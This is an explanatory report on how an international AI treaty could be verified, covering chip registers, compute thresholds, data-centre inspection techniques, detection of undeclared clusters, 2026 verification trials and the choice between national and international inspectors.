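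A chip register could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect phones or ordinary computers. Countries would find it hard to stockpile chips before breaking the rules, because chips go out of date within a few years. Stopping a shipment of chips is also much easier than identifying every product made with the help of AI.

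Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of the wider US-China rivalry, fears of espionage and China's objections to American chip controls. Such an agency could set common rules for American allies and for countries that want to buy their chips. But it could not inspect China, the United States' main competitor, so it would do little to reassure either country that the other was holding back.

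Belfield regards Trager's design and his own as points on a spectrum. The OPCW, which relies on national authorities as well as its own inspectors, already combines elements of both.

### Auditing only the largest models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional treaty". If a training run exceeded a computing threshold, auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft, and how its managers handle risk. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. This treaty would let developers continue if the audits went well, whereas MIRI's proposed treaty would ban models above its main limit, with few exceptions.

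The network could draw on institutes that Britain, Japan, Singapore and others have already set up, instead of recruiting all its own inspectors. But these institutes belong to national governments, and one might have to help stop its own country's leading company.

The threshold is hard to set. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international agreements used thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some researchers want to review the figure once a year and others every couple of months. They also disagree about what to count. If the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10²³ to train a model and another 4 × 10²³ to improve it later, the model is over the threshold only if the second stage counts.

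Once a model exceeds the threshold, the auditors have to decide whether it is dangerous, which is harder than measuring the computing power. Small changes in a question's wording can alter test results considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

A good score can also be ambiguous. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous viruses is probably little help to someone trying to make one, but correct answers don't prove that an amateur could use them to make a virus in a laboratory. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. An agency that had to prove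 a model was dangerous could spend years arguing with a company about test results, while a breach of a computing limit would be much easier to establish.

### The case against the nuclear model

Much of this work draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* analysis, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, objects that AI differs from nuclear technology because people can copy models, private companies lead development, and AI has uses in almost every sector.

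The IAEA's basic method works poorly for AI models because they can be copied. Inspectors can draw up an annual balance for plutonium because a kilogram that leaves one plant is no longer there. If someone copies a model's weights, an inspector who checks the original file will find nothing missing. It is also relatively easy to notice a nuclear programme's reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. Once a developer has released a model openly, governments can do very little to stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

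Private ownership also puts important decisions outside government. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, observes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, while the heads of AI companies decide whether to release their most powerful models. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, thinks a technology this dangerous should be under strict control precisely because companies own it, as he argues in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can reach private plants through national law, so private ownership is not a decisive objection. But an AI agency would have to deal with companies whose products change much faster than a chemical plant does.

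AI's variety of uses makes it harder to inspect than uranium. Enrichment changes uranium physically, so an inspector can measure whether it is at 4% or 60%. A chip used to train a banned model looks the same as one used only to answer customers' questions, and one cluster can do both in the same day. Experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. But a model that can find software weaknesses for the software's owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models and draws attention away from AI's economic benefits.

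The nuclear system may not deserve all the credit it gets either. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of the same analysis, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's inspections, but it would also need powerful governments to back it.

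### Why clusters can be counted, and for how long

Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training it requires huge and expensive equipment. Many steps in the supply of AI chips are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. Trager and colleagues add that computing power, unlike software, is "rivalrous", meaning that if one developer has a chip, nobody else has it.

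The largest training runs have also grown quickly. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run that large would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, so no government could easily hide it.

This answers much of the objection about copying if the agency regulates training rather than trying to account for every copy of a finished model. But this answer holds only while developers need large clusters to train more powerful models.

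They may not need them for long. Belfield admits that his case would be much weaker if developers found far better algorithms or could spread training across many sites. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, a fall to a third each year, the computing power needed halves about every seven and a half months. The future rate is uncertain, so it is worth comparing several. On their assumptions about chip speed, a developer would need about 13,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If algorithms improved steadily, the number of H100s needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall as follows:

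| Computing needed falls each year to | Today | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 13,000 | 1,600 | 410 |
| A third | 13,000 | 480 | 54 |
| A fifth | 13,000 | 100 | 4 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a run that needs a conspicuous site today would need fewer than 1,000 chips within about four years, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site that small. Belfield accepts the risk that a chip agreement could also speed up this progress, because countries that couldn't buy enough chips would try harder to make do with fewer.

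Better algorithms help the largest developers too, so the most capable models will probably still come from the largest clusters. An agency concerned only with the most advanced models could therefore regulate only those clusters. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous, for example because it lets an amateur make a biological weapon, smaller developers will eventually reach it as well. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would add more sites to inspect. Regulating large clusters could therefore give governments control for several years, but probably not permanently.

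### Would the powers that run the agency accept its burdens?

Belfield concedes that critics could say his Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips, would have to satisfy the agency. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply chain, would control the sales.

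A team at a hackathon coded 128 arms control agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the right to challenge a finding. Inspection powers and burdens tended to increase together, but the right to challenge findings did not increase to match. Agreements between two parties had stronger inspection and heavier duties than agreements with many members, which offered more consultation. These results are only suggestive, because the coding shows which provisions exist but not which countries are subject to them. By this measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild.

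Even identical rules can favour some countries. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on plant inspections favours countries with the largest chemical industries. It also matters which countries help make the rules. MIRI's draft would give members outside its council no vote, while Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on their organization's board for countries without leading AI developers. Those countries could influence the standards, but the board would still depend on the largest markets to enforce its decisions.

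Most countries have few large clusters, so inspections would be a small burden for them. They have more reason to worry about losing access to chips and useful models under rules they did not write. Such a country might decide it would gain more from building its own AI than from obeying the rules. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with it anyway.

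Countries could have a reason to cooperate on AI that they lack with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon may protect the country that owns it, but an AI system that nobody can control would endanger its builders along with everyone else. A government that took this danger seriously would gain no safety by leaving the treaty, but one that saw AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power would have much the same reasons to stay out as India had.

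## What inspectors could establish at an AI data centre

Suppose the United States and China have joined a treaty like MIRI's draft, and inspectors visit a data centre that one of them has declared, with 100,000 H100 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers. No such inspection has taken place, but researchers have worked out most of the steps. Inspectors could carry out some of them today. Others depend on devices that engineers have yet to build, or to test against a determined opponent.

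### Counting the chips

The inspectors would first compare the building with its plans, as IAEA inspectors do at a new fuel plant. They would look for rooms missing from the plans and check whether the power supply, cooling and outgoing cables match the declared number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that, so this site should need about 140 megawatts. If the grid connection could supply twice as much, the inspectors would ask why, though the company might just be planning to expand.

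Next, the team needs an inventory. Krawec, who looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, suggests that operators list the ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems as well as the AI chips. The longer list would help inspectors spot mismatches, such as network equipment for 15,000 servers in a building with 12,500. Operators would send the list to the agency in confidence, as governments do with nuclear declarations.

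To check the list, inspectors can use the same sampling rule as for cans of plutonium. They choose chips at random and compare each one's serial number with the register. If a check takes five minutes, the work comes to:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap | Working days for one inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 31 |
| 16 | 17,000 | About 180 |

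A thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in 12 days, but one inspector could very probably discover within three days that they were missing. Inspectors would be much less likely to notice 16 missing chips, but those would need about two years to reach the limit, so the agency could reasonably accept a lower chance of detecting the loss. Checking all eight chips in each opened server saves little work. If the 1,000 missing chips came from 125 whole servers, inspectors would still have to open about 300 servers for the same 95% chance of discovering the loss.

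Security cameras could save inspectors from recounting the chips at every visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using cameras to make sure that declared chips stay in the building, and think governments could begin such inspections immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that another camera records anyone who tampers with it.

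Seals would be more of a nuisance at a data centre than at a plutonium store because technicians often have to repair the machines. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day, and inspectors would need a record of every chip technicians replaced.

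Some checks might not require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which deals with American export controls, describes inspections by live video, in which officials or accredited auditors connect to the data centre on an agreed day. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. This can identify a region, though not a building. But each chip would need a secret key to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the method fails if someone extracts the key.

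### From chips to computations

Even a perfect count of the chips does not show what they are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has many more civilian uses than nuclear material.

Electricity meters provide a rough check on whether chips are running. If the operator says it switched off half the chips in March, power use should have fallen sharply. The meters are less informative about what running chips are doing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as molecular simulation or financial modelling. Nobody has published a study of how often a check based on power use would raise false alarms.

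Software that also measured network traffic and how hard the processors and memory were working recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that research were not trying to hide anything, and even at 95% accuracy, most flagged jobs would be innocent if violations were rare. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs in a month, ten of them forbidden training runs, and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 500 innocent jobs. A flagged job would therefore have only about a 2% chance of being a violation. The agency could use the software to choose which jobs to examine, but it couldn't accuse anyone based on a flag alone.

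The more ambitious approach is to keep accounts of computing time, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. The operator declares every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the agency works out whether the unexplained time is enough to have carried out a violation.

In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 720,000 would still be enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. That is more than twice the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a banned run. Compliance with Miotti's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to verify, because the whole cluster would need about four months to reach it.

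Power meters are unlikely to measure the data centre's computing this precisely. Lucid Computing, a start-up developing verification equipment, aims to estimate an H100's computing from its power use to within 10%. A 10% error at this data centre would amount to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough for 26 banned runs. Enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's therefore requires a much more detailed record of what the chips do.

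### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could check an operator's log of its computing work by repeating some of that work. The log contains the programs, data and results, and the operator gives the agency a hash of each entry. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the entry. If anyone changes the entry, it no longer matches the hash, but the agency cannot reconstruct the entry from the hash. Later, inspectors choose entries at random and run the same programs on computers that both sides trust. If the results differ from the log, they ask the operator why.

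The sampling rule also applies here. Suppose the operator divides a month's work into a million equal entries, 1,000 of them false. A random sample of about 3,000 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Those 3,000 entries represent 0.3% of the cluster's work, so about 300 trusted chips could repeat them in a month. The 1,000 false entries would represent about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors could probably detect a violation well below the draft's limit for new models.

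Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", since each government would have to believe that the other could neither steal secrets from it nor falsify its results. Reruns also may not match the original output exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which sometimes changes what a model produces. Inspectors would need to know how much variation is normal.

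Repeating declared work also does little to reveal work that the operator left out of the log. One way to limit such work is to make the operator erase the machines' memory at unpredictable times. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tested a method of proving that the memory has been erased. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the server must calculate enough random-looking data to fill its memory. The verifier then requests values from random locations. If the server can return them immediately, it must have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

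The proof works only if storing the values is quicker than recalculating them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* allows one millisecond for a reply. The processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, while recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. The first version of the calculation would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, but dividing the memory into small sections cut this to minutes. From tests on NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100, Amodo's engineers estimate 43 minutes for one unit of a newer and larger system, the GB200, excluding its disks, which could take more than 24 hours. No operator would willingly stop a commercial data centre for a day at a time, so inspectors could probably use the method only if the disks were separate or engineers found a faster way to erase them.

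A simpler measure would limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still answer customers' questions, because text requires little data. Training a model across groups would be slow, because the chips have to repeatedly exchange adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes about 44 hours over a 100-megabit connection. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit, so the agency would have to keep reviewing it.

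### Protecting models and code

Most technical proposals try to let inspectors check facts about an AI company's models and data without seeing them, because an inspector who copied a model's weights could take the company's most valuable product.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes one complete system. Cankaya assumes that the two sides are rival states with the best hackers in the world, each trying to cheat or to steal. Small network taps would observe the traffic on the data centre's cables and give the inspectors only hashes of it, while the operator kept the traffic itself. When the inspectors picked a hash, the operator would feed the original data into a sealed set of computers inside the building, which would report only what the treaty allowed, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Confidential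 data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The OPCW's portable chemical analyser works on the same principle.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each could calculate the same results on its own equipment and compare them. The operator could also watch everything the inspectors' devices sent out. But people would have to guard the equipment all the time. Cankaya's design includes continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals and other parts.

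The taps seem affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost. Tapping the traffic between chips inside the building, where the volume is far greater, would add 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside connections and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones. Stock exchanges already use similar devices. But splitting the light in a fibre weakens the signal, and engineers don't yet know whether every connection inside an AI cluster could tolerate this. Tapping copper cables, which link chips over short distances, would be costly and take at least a year to prepare.

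Inspectors would also need a way to tell a fault from a violation. A hash can fail to match because a cosmic ray has flipped a bit or the checking software has a bug. If one check in 1,000 failed for such reasons, a monthly sample of 3,000 would produce three false alarms at this data centre, and 500 similar sites would produce 1,500. The treaty would soon collapse if the agency treated each one as cheating, but if it dismissed them all, a cheater could blame the equipment too. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps that each reveal more information until the cause is clear, but has not yet worked out a procedure.

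### Six layers of verification

Inspectors could also use evidence from outside the data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of checking compliance with an AI agreement in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They considered rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months and interviewed 18 experts.

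| Layer | What it involves | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run | Governments may not trust the chips' makers | Needs research; some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices observe data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research and trials |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, for comparison with declared work | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers | Needs research and trials |
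| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Officials question employees and compare their answers | People may lie successfully | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | In use for other treaties |

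Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, but that someone could probably get round the three technical layers today. An agency set up now would therefore rely on people for much of its evidence about how the chips were being used.

Evidence from employees becomes more likely as a secret project grows. If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With only ten people, it is 18%. The real probabilities are unknown, and fear or patriotism could deter everyone at once. But whistleblowers would probably be more likely to expose a big company's training run than one by a small military team.

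Combining the layers can also make detection more likely. If each of the six had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they worked independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would expose it (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice they would sometimes fail together, for example because one government controlled both the building and its employees.

Ansari looked more closely at hardware and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear way to build them. Some of the ratings are:

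| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records of chip use and billing | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Software that recognises training | Currently deployable if operators cooperate; near-term if they don't |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Near-term |
| Counters inside chips that record operations securely | Requires R&D |

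The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but the company designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Adding secure circuits need not make chips much bigger. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use less than 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion on an H100.

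The bigger problem is time. By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years. By then, some dangerous training might fit on clusters too small for the agency to know about. Devices that engineers can add to existing chips seem more promising, even if they are less precise.

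*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about timing. It concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, using special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. It is much more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, where inspections would be politically very difficult. So a treaty could probably cover the training of a military model in a large data centre sooner than its use in a drone.

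### Finding undeclared clusters

None of these checks would reveal a building that inspectors didn't know about. How easy it is to find depends largely on its size. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, needs 14 megawatts and requires building a substation, cooling equipment and often a new hall. Satellite pictures can show the construction, and infrared images can show the heat. A cluster of 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital, and could fit inside an existing factory. A cluster of 100 needs less electricity than many supermarkets.

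Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. The threshold is not exact, because a cluster of 2,000 in an empty warehouse might attract attention while one of 5,000 next to an aluminium plant might not. Electricity companies' records could reveal unusual customers, but a foreign government can't usually see them. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers, because neither is reliable enough alone.

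The agency could also use supply records to compare the number of AI chips sold to a country with the number in its declared data centres. If the records showed a million chips and inspectors could find only 950,000, the country would have to explain the other 50,000. A similar gap in Iraq's imports of growth medium helped UN inspectors expose its biological weapons programme.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than finding secret buildings. Tracking would also remain useful if developers learned to train one model across many small sites. But it works best for chips that leave the factory after the treaty starts. Companies have already resold, scrapped or smuggled many older ones, often without reliable records. If a country had a million chips and 1% of the entries were wrong, the agency would know that chips were missing but not where to look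 for them, and the 10,000 doubtful chips could equip ten clusters of 1,000.

To account for existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply records with compulsory registration, electricity data, intelligence, tips from employees and challenge inspections. An analyst might find that a company had bought 1,000 chips without registering them and had recently ordered a larger power connection for one of its warehouses. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they might justify an inspection.

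Some of this work could begin without a treaty. Krawec rates a public database of AI information, modelled on the IAEA's, as highly feasible because researchers could build it without any government's permission. It could hold patents, company announcements, scientific papers and shipping data, labelled by country, company, model and type of hardware. Voluntary reports from developers are the next most feasible. Companies already publish descriptions of new models, and Krawec would encourage them to add figures on computing use, incidents and outside audits. Compulsory hardware lists are the least feasible of the three. Public information about a secret cluster will always be patchy, but a database would give future inspectors several years of records to compare with a government's first declaration.

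### Trials in 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of the system. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model that kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI and the safety questions hidden from Google. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both organisations first approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of Google's computers. The weights and questions entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

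The test showed that an outsider can examine a commercial model without getting a copy of it. But Google cooperated, and the test ran in Google's own enclave. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for such tests between hostile states. A treaty agency would also have to establish that the model in the enclave was the one the company actually used.

Other trials deal with the data centre itself. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building, which uses network taps and repeats sampled work on a rack of H200s. Lucid offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, to try out power, network and physical checks. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee them AI chips, and they must agree to publish what they find.

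Lucid Computing's most ambitious trial is at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, each with eight H100s, that will do ordinary work while the equipment checks claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. The institute's own team will try to defeat the equipment, without showing Lucid the test plan beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing.

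The project is due to take 18 months. Besides the 10% limit on errors in power-based estimates, its targets include detecting any unauthorised movement of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level. Lucid has published the design and targets but no results yet. It says that the system is not good enough for a treaty, that it cannot check undeclared chips, and that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers with 16 chips to a data centre with 100,000.

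These trials concentrate on equipment. Lucid, citing a progress review by Amodo, says that work is behind schedule on physical security, audits and making sure that network taps are correctly installed. Governments could help without waiting for better devices by holding trial inspections like those at chemical plants in the 1980s. A government could let a visiting team spend a week at one of its data centres counting chips, checking cables and interviewing staff, while its own security officials noted every secret the visitors might have learned.

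## Who would do the inspecting: rival states' teams or an international staff

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy missiles in 1987, they sent their own officials to inspect each other's bases and factories instead of setting up an agency to do it. This arrangement, known as party-on-party inspection, is the main alternative to an international staff like that of the IAEA or the OPCW.

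### Thirty Americans outside a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries had three years to destroy 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work. In the first 90 days, American teams carried out 115 inspections and Soviet teams inspected 31 sites, according to International Information Programs, a former State Department office.

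The factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow, was harder to inspect. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked similar, and the SS-25 left the factory by rail inside a large canister, so occasional visits could not rule out that some canisters held SS-20s. The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the factory and check what left it. In return, up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live beside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. The first 19 Americans reached Votkinsk in July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

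The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look inside the canisters. Soviet officials objected to how it worked, and in early 1990 the dispute delayed its use. The two sides settled this between themselves by changing some technical details and procedures, according to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website. They also had a joint commission for such disputes, which met 26 times in 13 years.

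Each government needed escorts as well as inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that counterintelligence officers were among the Americans who received Soviet teams. The American general in charge promised that escorts would accompany the Soviet inspectors in Utah at all times, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the general's agency had 760 people by 1994, although by then it was also working on several other treaties.

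The INF treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended on schedule on 31 May 2001. By then the Americans had carried out 770 and the Russians 440, according to Interfax's *RF, US MILITARY OBSERVERS HOLD LAST ROTATION UNDER INF TREATY*. The treaty's ban had no end date, but when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, neither side still had the right to inspect. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have prevented this, since a different Russian manufacturer had developed the missile.

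### New START's yearly quotas

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It had no resident inspectors, but each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

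The treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year for the 35 Russian sites it covered, but Russia had to keep its whole list accurate because it didn't know which missile the Americans would pick. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel to the United States. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty could run for ten years plus an extension of up to five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). It expired on 5 February 2026.

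Governments that deeply distrusted each other successfully used their own teams to inspect one another for years, and the results went straight to the people who would have to act on them. But the inspections stopped as soon as one government saw more advantage in stopping. An international staff might not have done better, since Iran and North Korea shut out the IAEA in much the same way.

### What 99 treaty mechanisms show

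At a two-day event in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University to compare who does the inspecting in different treaties (*Who Watches?*). The database covers 99 verification mechanisms, or provisions for checking compliance, in agreements from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). Among the multilateral mechanisms, 53% also rely on the parties' own inspectors, while 47% give the job to an institution, either an existing one or one that the treaty creates.

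The number of inspection arrangements explains part of the difference. If each of n members inspects every other, the treaty needs n × (n − 1) of them, which is two for two countries, 380 for 20, and more than 37,000 for the OPCW's 193 members. Most of those governments couldn't afford to inspect anyone. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

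Institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when countries are adversaries. However, the figure counts what treaties provide for, whether or not countries use it, and no OPCW member has ever requested the challenge inspection its treaty allows.

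The sample is also small. The 99 mechanisms come from only 31 agreements by one team's count and 33 by the other's, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent of each other. Many of the bilateral ones are between Washington and Moscow, which may have preferred their own inspectors because of their rivalry or military secrets rather than because there were only two parties. So the figures show an association between the number of parties and the type of inspector, but not which type works better.

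For AI, Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization from the start, modelled on the OPCW but with continuous remote monitoring as its main tool. They found that institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties that inspect each other. In their proposal, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would remove one reason why challenge inspections go unused, although false alarms would also trigger some inspections.

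For the United States and China, having treaty members inspect each other, as in MIRI's draft, seems more realistic, since each has the money and experts to do it. Other countries would gain more from an international staff, because Singapore or Brazil could hardly send teams to every large data centre in the world. A treaty could use both, with American and Chinese teams at each other's largest sites and international inspectors at those sites and elsewhere. That would be expensive, but other members would at least see when the teams disagreed.

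### Skills and pay

An AI inspectorate would need people with different skills. Technicians would count chips and check seals. Network engineers would examine cables and taps, and chip security specialists would look for tampering. Machine learning engineers would read training code and decide whether a rerun of an operator's work matches the original. The agency would also need accountants to trace chip sales, interviewers to question researchers, and interpreters and lawyers to help with almost all of this work.

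Machine learning engineers would be the hardest to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even an engineer earning $500,000 would give up about three-quarters of their pay to take the top inspector salary. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid alternatives.

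But most of the jobs don't require such engineers. Someone who maintains servers can compare serial numbers, and an electrician can check a power supply. If 5% of an agency's 1,000 staff were senior machine learning engineers, it would need 50 of them, and paying each $500,000 a year would cost $25 million. Member governments could afford this, though they might object to paying an inspector more than a head of government. They could also lend engineers from their own agencies or hire them on short contracts.

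A limit on service like the OPCW's seven years might do less damage in AI, where seven-year-old knowledge would be less useful. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months. But inspectors who expect to leave soon may hesitate to write a damaging report about a company they hope to join, such as NVIDIA or OpenAI. The agency could require a waiting period before former inspectors join a company they have inspected, but that would make a low-paid job even less attractive.

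### Loyalty and vetting

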